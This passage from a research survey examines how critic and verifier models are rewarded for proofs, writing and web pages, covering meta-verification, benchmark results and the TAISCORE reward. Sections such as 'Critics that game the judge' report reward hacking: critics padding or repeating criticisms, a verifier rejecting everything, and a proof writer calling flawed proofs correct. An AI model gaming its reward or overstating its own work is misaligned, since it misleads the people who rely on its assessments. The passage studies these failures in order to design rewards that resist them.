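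| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues' reward is still 1 when the verdict is right but the reasons are poor, whereas multiplication can reduce the reward in that case to 0. Multiplication also makes an error by the meta-verifier more harmful, because it can cancel the whole reward for a correct analysis.

With the third factor, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Verdict accuracy alone would not have shown this improvement. But the meta-verifier's grades were also the reward, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert grades on the new analyses would be better evidence.

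The researchers later used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and several meta-verifications check every analysis that reports a fault. An analysis is upheld if most of its meta-verifications confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method depends on their observation that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

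### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The same system trains a model to write proofs and assess them. At first, the proof writer tended to call its own work correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore had it add an analysis and a score to each proof, and rewarded both parts:

reward = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

The verifier supplies the proof score. R_score now measures how close the writer's score is to the verifier's, and R_meta measures the quality of the writer's analysis. If the format is right and the analysis is otherwise sound, the possibilities include:

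| Proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 more than denying it. Repairing the proof earns much more, so the writer's best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before finishing.

On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, proofs improved as the writer had more rounds to assess and revise them. The proofs it scored highest out of 32 attempts were also much better than average. The system's verifier graded these proofs, but human experts graded its competition proofs. Those solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

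For the competitions, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best using the faults it had found. The experts' grades are good evidence that the whole process works, but they don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the competition results include no version trained without it.

### Verifiers against expert analyses

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers from several developers on 888 proofs written by models. Experts had read each proof to the end, marked its errors and separated fatal ones from those a small correction would fix. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each verifier's reasons with the experts' analysis. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, which again suggests that a model can judge a critique well when it has a reliable reference.

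| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for reasons that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 did not give adequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 fell short on only about one in thirteen, but it rejected just over a third of the invalid proofs. Claude's rejections are therefore more reliable, but GPT-5.5 is more useful to someone who wants to catch every invalid proof.

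GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a routine omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Such a critique can describe the proof accurately and still give the wrong verdict, so a judge has to check both that the fault exists and that it matters.

Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier with each kind of reward. They scored it by balanced F1, which combines the shares of valid proofs accepted and invalid proofs rejected. Rewarding the verdict raised the score from 61.5 to 66.4, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 69.0. The 2.6-point difference is based on 94 proofs, so it may be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues and DeCert also found gains. In DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, rewarding reasons left verdict accuracy unchanged.

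Repeated checks helped less than independent checks would have. The final verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks accept it. A single check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the checks' errors were independent, only 0.814^8, or 19%, of valid proofs would pass all eight. But 79.4% did, so the checks mostly gave the same verdict, even when they were wrong. Using eight checks instead of one raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%.

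### Critics that game the judge

Rewarding a critic for its reasons gives it something new to exploit. Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the critic covered. The critic learned to produce long lists of criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The bonus requires an F1 score above 0.5, which such lists would miss. If the human named one fatal error and the critic listed it among ten arguments, its recall would be 1 but its precision only 0.1, for an F1 score of 0.18. Even a list of three arguments would score exactly 0.5 and miss the bonus.

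The critic still gamed its reward after the change to F1. After long training, it began to repeat the same criticism, and its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repetition first and give a score of 0 if it found any. This rule addresses only repetition, and a critic may find other ways to game the reward.

The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* has a similar weakness. It multiplies the verdict reward by average precision, which is higher when reasons that match the human's come early in the list. If the human gave four reasons and the critic's first and third match, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.16. But a false reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the score, and a lucky match there raises it slightly, so the reward still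 favours longer lists. The test limited critics to five reasons, but training did not. The share of human reasons recovered rose from 25% to 37% with this reward, after falling under training on verdicts alone.

Critics can also game a reward based on verdicts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CRITIQUE TO VERIFY*, found that a verifier trained mostly on wrong solutions learned to answer "False" to everything. Balancing right and wrong solutions in the training data addressed this. A model wrote the verifier's first example critiques while looking at the correct solution, and the researchers kept every critique whose verdict was right. Seeing the solution probably improved the reasons, but the filter would still keep a critique with a right verdict and an invented fault.

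A reward computed by a fixed rule is harder to game than one given by a model. In OmniVerifier-M1, the critic draws a box around the faulty part of an image, and the reward is the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A larger box doesn't help unless it fits the fault better. Training with this rule gave almost the same accuracy as having a model compare written explanations (66.1% against 66.2% for one model and 67.1% against 67.0% for another), and computing the reward took a fraction of the time. But the box shows only where the fault is, so a critic could earn the full reward without knowing what is wrong.

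## Judging critique, revision and result together

An accurate critique followed by a correct answer doesn't show that the critique led to the answer, since the reviser may have solved the problem again without using it. Checking the critique and the revision separately can't rule this out. A judge also has to check whether the revision makes the change proposed in the critique.

Language teachers also use the word "uptake". *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) draws on a 1997 study by Lyster and Ranta, in which corrective feedback engaged learners most when it led to uptake and the teacher helped them repair a sentence without supplying the correct form straight away. A learner who repeats a supplied form may only be imitating it. In Case E, the reviser likewise copies "the answer is 3", so complete uptake shows only that it can copy.

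### Correct warnings that change nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured detection, uptake and repair separately on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. It compared two ways of organising copies of the same model, gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline design, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor answers it, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back. In the broadcast design, three peers discuss a shared answer, and all must approve it.

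| Measure | Pipeline | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Wrong first answers that the team repaired | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Wrong first answers where the team neglected the critique | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

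The pipeline had the more reliable reviewer but made fewer repairs. It tried to fix 51.2% of its wrong first answers and succeeded with 21.5% of those, while the broadcast team tried 73.8% and succeeded with 34.8%. If the pipeline had tried as often as the broadcast team at its own success rate, it would have repaired about 16% of its wrong answers. That would close a third of the gap, and the other two thirds come from its lower success rate.

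When the executor was required to acknowledge each critique, it did so, but its answer changed after only 17.5% of the useful ones, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context raised that share to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline, although the answer changed after just 22.7% of useful critiques. Changing the answer after more critiques therefore doesn't always come with more right answers. Changing it in response to a false critique also does harm, which is why the broadcast team abandoned more of its right answers.

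A changed answer is only a rough sign that a model used a critique, since the change may not be the one the critic requested. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, examined the text of revisions. They gave models detailed feedback on failed attempts at code, expert tasks and complicated instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the feedback before them and judged that 22% met none of the requests, 34% met some and 44% met all. Another Claude model chose the same category for 80% of a sample. Some revisions that met every request still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

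In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline off-topic questions. It answers a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant and receives feedback that it should have declined. In its revisions, it keeps the argument and changes only the job it recommends, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. In another example, the tests call a function by a name that Qwen3 Coder Flash did not use. The model correctly describes the mismatch in its explanation, but calls it a copying error in the problem and submits the old name again.

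### Feedback Friction

The best-known test of this problem gives models feedback that should be nearly ideal. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, had a solver answer a question and, if it was wrong, try again with feedback for up to ten rounds. They used three kinds of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an analysis by the solver itself, which could see the right answer and, where one existed, a worked solution
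- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini with the same information

A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking). The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, factual questions and long multiplication.

Better feedback helped a lot. With GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than with the bare statement. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off below the target, which is the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by using all the sound feedback. Even the best solvers stayed 15 to 25% below the target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on the science questions of GPQA.

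Another model, o4-mini, then classified the questions that the two Claude solvers never got right. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and solver, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver did not incorporate sound feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. But the highest percentages come from few questions. AIME has only 30 problems, and the 85.7% for one solver on GPQA would be consistent with six of seven failures.

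"Resistance" also covers two problems. A solver may ignore a correction, or it may accept the correction but be unable to carry it out, as in case D. The multiplication tasks suggest that inability matters. Both Claude solvers became almost perfect at multiplying ordinary five-digit numbers, but no solver got above 20% when the same task used base 16. The feedback was less reliable in base 16, and the target took account of that, but a model that can't do the arithmetic will fail even if it accepts the correction.

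GPQA offers clearer evidence that models repeat wrong answers. Its questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong one would reach the correct answer by its fourth attempt. Any question still unsolved after ten rounds must therefore involve repetition or an unreadable answer. The researchers found that solvers often returned to the same one or two options.

The solver sometimes had a reasonable argument for keeping an answer that was marked wrong. On a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback suggested that another cereal came first but didn't plainly rule out wheat, and the model chose wheat again. Historians commonly credit Borlaug's wheat with starting the Green Revolution, so the answer key is at least debatable.

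Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this resistance but did not find one. It did not vary with the solver's confidence, its likely familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different solvers got stuck on different questions. Raising the randomness of the output at each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but eliminating answers can help even a solver that ignores the critique.

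*Feedback That Backfires* points to one possible cause, at least in small models. After a failed tool call, the models repeated exactly the same call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, and the error message made little difference. Solvers in the Feedback Friction experiment also saw all their earlier wrong answers, so a similar tendency to copy could have affected them.

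Models made better use of feedback in other tests. *RefineBench* (2025) covers 1,000 problems in 11 fields and scores answers against checklists. Most models gained little from refining their answers over five turns on their own but improved substantially when they received feedback. On the instruction-following test used by Yen and colleagues, seven models solved between 93% and 100% of 30 tasks within five attempts when told which requirements they had failed, compared with between 50% and 83% in five independent attempts. Feedback that names an unmet requirement often specifies exactly what to add, but a model told which step is wrong in a competition problem still has to solve the problem.

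### The TAISCORE reward

Kim and colleagues designed a reward for writing tasks that takes uptake into account. They call it TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads all four texts of a round (x, y0, c and y1) and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- **Critique quality:** whether the critique is faithful to the first answer, specific, important and practical enough to act on.
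- **Uptake:** whether the revised answer follows the critique.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed.
- **Faithfulness to the prompt:** whether both the critique and the revision stay within the original instruction.

The judge then writes a final score, also from 1 to 10, and only this score serves as the reward. No formula connects it to the diagnostic scores. The judge is instructed to give high scores only to critiques that identify important faults and lead to improvement when the reviser follows them, and to give low scores when the critique is vague or unfaithful, or when the revision improves for unrelated reasons.

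During training, the critic writes four critiques of the same first answer, and a reviser applies each one separately. GRPO then compares the four rewards. The question, first answer and reviser are the same for all four, so they can't explain a difference in reward, although chance and the judge's errors still can.

The judge can assess whether the revision matches the critique, but not whether the critique caused it. If a story has a weak ending, a reviser might rewrite it without being told to, and a critique that recommended the change would still get credit. Generating another revision without a critique, and subtracting its score from that of the critiqued revision, would show how much the critique added. Kim and colleagues made that comparison when they tested the trained critic, and matched critiques beat every control. They did not make it part of the reward.

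### Larger critics and larger revisers

The case for judging uptake rests partly on Kim and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, described earlier, in which larger revisers improved the results much more than larger critics did. The experiment used untrained models on 1,000 WritingBench tasks and also measured uptake. The average changes on a ten-point scale were:

| Change | Rating of the critique | Uptake | Gain from revision |
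|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (five comparisons) | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger reviser (four comparisons) | Same critique | +1.29 | +0.39 |

Larger revisers followed the same critique much more closely than smaller ones did, but revisers followed larger critics' advice slightly less on average. The martial-arts story described earlier is one example of the second pattern. In another, a 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a love poem of 12 to 14 lines with varied line lengths, a seasonal progression and a quiet ending. The 8-billion-parameter reviser used several of the suggested images but wrote 17 lines, more than the original task allowed, and ended with a cosmic declaration. When a smaller critic asked for local changes to the same poem, such as replacing stock metaphors, the reviser made them.

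These results are weaker evidence against the value of good critiques than they may appear. The larger critics' critiques were rated only about a fifth of a point higher, so revisers had little extra quality to benefit from, which partly explains why the gain was only 0.09. A test with critiques that differed widely in quality could show a much stronger connection.

### Results of training with TAISCORE

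To test the reward, Kim and colleagues trained critics in different ways and used their critiques to improve Qwen3-8B, which wrote a first answer to each question and then revised it with a critique. A judge that could not see the critique selected revisions that were better than the first answer. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable. The scores below are for the answers the model writes after this training, not for revisions.

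| Source of critiques | WritingBench | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative text | Research reports: key points covered | Research reports: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.33 | 34.86 | 39.14 | 71.93 | 81.89 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b | 75.41 | 36.01 | 50.93 | 73.46 | 82.51 |
| Critic trained on outcome only | 75.63 | 35.35 | 45.14 | 74.37 | 82.38 |
| Critic trained on critique quality only | 75.18 | 35.51 | 49.75 | 74.19 | 82.32 |
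| Critic trained with TAISCORE | 75.96 | 36.48 | 53.78 | 75.21 | 82.63 |
| TAISCORE, with joint training | 76.72 | 39.84 | 54.62 | 76.14 | 83.15 |

TAISCORE did better than the two simpler rewards on every measure, but often only slightly. On WritingBench it improved the original model by 3.63 points, compared with 3.30 for the outcome reward alone. This 0.33-point difference is larger than the variation between repeated sets of answers from one trained model (standard deviation about 0.1). However, the researchers did not repeat the training, so a second run might widen the gap or remove it. On HelloBench's open questions, TAISCORE's lead of 1.1 points over the outcome reward is smaller than the standard deviation of either score (about 2.6). Its lead of 8.6 points on creative text is more convincing.

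Every method used only revisions that beat the first answer, so even the critic trained on critique quality benefited from an outcome check, which probably narrowed the differences between methods. When the same reviser used the critiques directly, without that selection, TAISCORE led the outcome reward by 0.67 points (gains of 2.78 and 2.11).

The outcome reward had only three values: 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for an equal one and 0 for a worse one. If 80% of revisions were better, all four in a group would score 1 about 41% of the time, and GRPO would have no reward differences to learn from in that group. TAISCORE's ten-point scale produces fewer ties, so part of its advantage may come from finer scoring, which an outcome judge could also provide.

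Joint training alternated between the critic and the answering model for three rounds, so that each new critic learned from the current model's mistakes. It added another 0.76 points on WritingBench. But the answering model also received new pairs in each round, while the other methods trained it only once, on pairs from the original model. Running three rounds with a fixed critic would show how much of the gain came from updating the critic.

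Three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench tasks without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAISCORE model to the original model 42 times to 3, and to the model trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques 35 times to 7. They preferred joint training to ordinary TAISCORE training 36 times to 5. They did not compare TAISCORE with models trained on the outcome or critique-quality reward, so the evidence that judging all four texts works better than judging fewer comes only from automatic judges.

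A critic worked best with the model it was trained with. Critics adapted to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 for the critic adapted to Qwen3-8B. Both transferred critics also did worse than the critic trained with Qwen3-8B on outcomes alone, so on this test matching the critic to its reviser mattered more than the choice of reward.

Claude Opus 4.8 was a second judge for 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. On pairs of revisions that neither judge scored as a tie, the two judges agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They shared at least one top choice on 89.5% of tasks, but ties for the top score make that figure hard to interpret. If each judge gave its top score to two of the four revisions at random, their choices would overlap 83% of the time. Agreement between two models also doesn't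 show that either can recognise a true critique.

### Four ways to combine the signals

TAISCORE leaves the weighing of critique, uptake and result to one judge. The other methods described so far use explicit rules. To compare them, let o be 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise. Let q be 1 if the critique correctly identifies the fault, 0.5 if it is true but identifies no fault, and 0 if it is false or empty. Let u be 1 if the reviser does what the critique asks, and v be 1 if the critique gives the right verdict. Three simple rewards are then:

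- **Product:** q × u × o
- **Conditional bonus:** o × (1 + 0.5 × q)
- **Second stage of staged training:** o + 0.2 × v

The product and the bonus adapt rewards that originally applied to the verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* multiplies the accuracy of a verifier's score by the quality of its reasons, and Wang and colleagues add a bonus for sound reasons when the verdict is right. Neither reward depends on a revision, so both would treat the critique in case D as a success. Once the reward also depends on the revised answer, D looks very different:

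| Case | Outcome only | Critique only (q) | Product | Conditional bonus | Second stage | Likely TAISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true diagnosis, carried out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | High |
| B: false diagnosis, ignored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | Low |
| C: "There may be an error" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Low |
| D: true diagnosis, badly carried out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Low to middling |
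| E: "The answer is 3" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 | Unclear |

The last column is a guess based on the judge's instructions. Only the product and the critique score separate A from B completely, but the product scores D's true critique as low as B's false one.

Training responds to average rewards, and A and D contain the same critique. Suppose the reviser succeeds with probability s after the true diagnosis but always recovers from the false one by re-solving. The average rewards are:

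| Reward | True diagnosis | False diagnosis | The true one earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | s | 1 | Never |
| Product | s | 0 | s is above 0 |
| Conditional bonus | 1.5 × s | 1 | s is above 2/3 |
| Second stage | s + 0.2 | 1.2 | Never |

The product rewards true critiques more than false ones even if the reviser rarely succeeds. But when s is 0, a true critique that the reviser can't act on gets the same reward as an invented one. One wrong judgement of q or u can also reduce the reward to zero. Such errors affect the bonus less, but it still gives 1 to a false or empty critique, and it favours true critiques only if the reviser is fairly capable. The second stage doesn't need a judge to read the critique, so it takes little compute and is hard to game, but it never checks the critique's reasons.

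Staged training has the most direct evidence in its favour. Xi and colleagues first rewarded verdicts alone and then added the result. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, tested that order on web pages. One model writes a page, criticises it and revises it. As critic, it reads the code and predicts which requirements the page fails, without seeing any test results. A browser then checks each requirement and supplies two training signals:

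- verdict accuracy = share of failed requirements judged correctly + share of satisfied ones judged correctly − 1
- improvement = average score of three revisions − score of the first page

A critic that approves everything gets a verdict accuracy of 0, because it is right about every satisfied requirement and wrong about every failed one. The table shows the scores of revised pages on two tests under different rewards for the critic:

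| Reward for the critic | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic; the model learns to write and revise | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Verdict accuracy only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Improvement + 0.2 × verdict accuracy throughout | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict accuracy for 15 updates, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Changing the order of the two signals raised the scores by 2.0 and 5.7 points. On WebRise, using a critic rewarded only for improvement led to worse results than using no critic. Meng and colleagues keep verdict accuracy as a signal in the second stage so that a better page can't make up for a wrong diagnosis. Since the same model writes, critiques and revises, changing the critic's reward can also affect how well it writes and revises.

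*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also adds a reward estimated from several revisions to a reward for the verdict, to reduce the credit for critiques that reach the right verdict through wrong steps. The combined reward improved both critiquing and answering compared with the verdict reward alone. It can help if false reasons usually lead to worse revisions, but it can't separate A from B when the reviser succeeds after both.

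### Useful to the reviser or true for the reader

Kim and colleagues define a useful critique as one that helps a particular reviser make the intended change, which is a good reply to the complaint that D's critique deserves more. If the reviser can't act on "192 is 27 × 7 + 3", a critic that writes "subtract 7 × 27 = 189 from 192" may help it more. Rewarding truth alone doesn't train the critic to find that wording. Critics matched to their reviser do better, which supports this view, as does the love poem, where modest advice achieved more than an ambitious redesign. For someone who only wants a better poem, usefulness to the reviser is the right standard.

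People who read the critiques need them to be true, whether or not they improve the revision. The false diagnosis "n+2 should be 5" does no harm if the reviser ignores it, but it misleads a person who trusts it. The true critique in D still informs that person even though the reviser failed. A false critique that prompts a good revision can be useful in Kim and colleagues' sense and still mislead readers.

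Their reward takes truth into account, since the judge considers whether the critique is faithful to the first answer. But the judge combines this with other considerations in a single score, and may let a clear improvement outweigh a doubtful claim. It would protect readers better to require that a critique be true before rewarding it for being useful. This would still depend on a judge that can recognise false claims, which models often can't do without a reliable reference.

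A critic that makes only true claims can still leave out important ones. TAISCORE gives the critic little reward for mentioning a fault that its reviser can't repair. If a story's plot is incoherent and a small reviser always fails to fix it, training will favour comments on the dialogue instead. Those comments may well improve the story, but an editor deciding whether to publish it would want to know about the plot.
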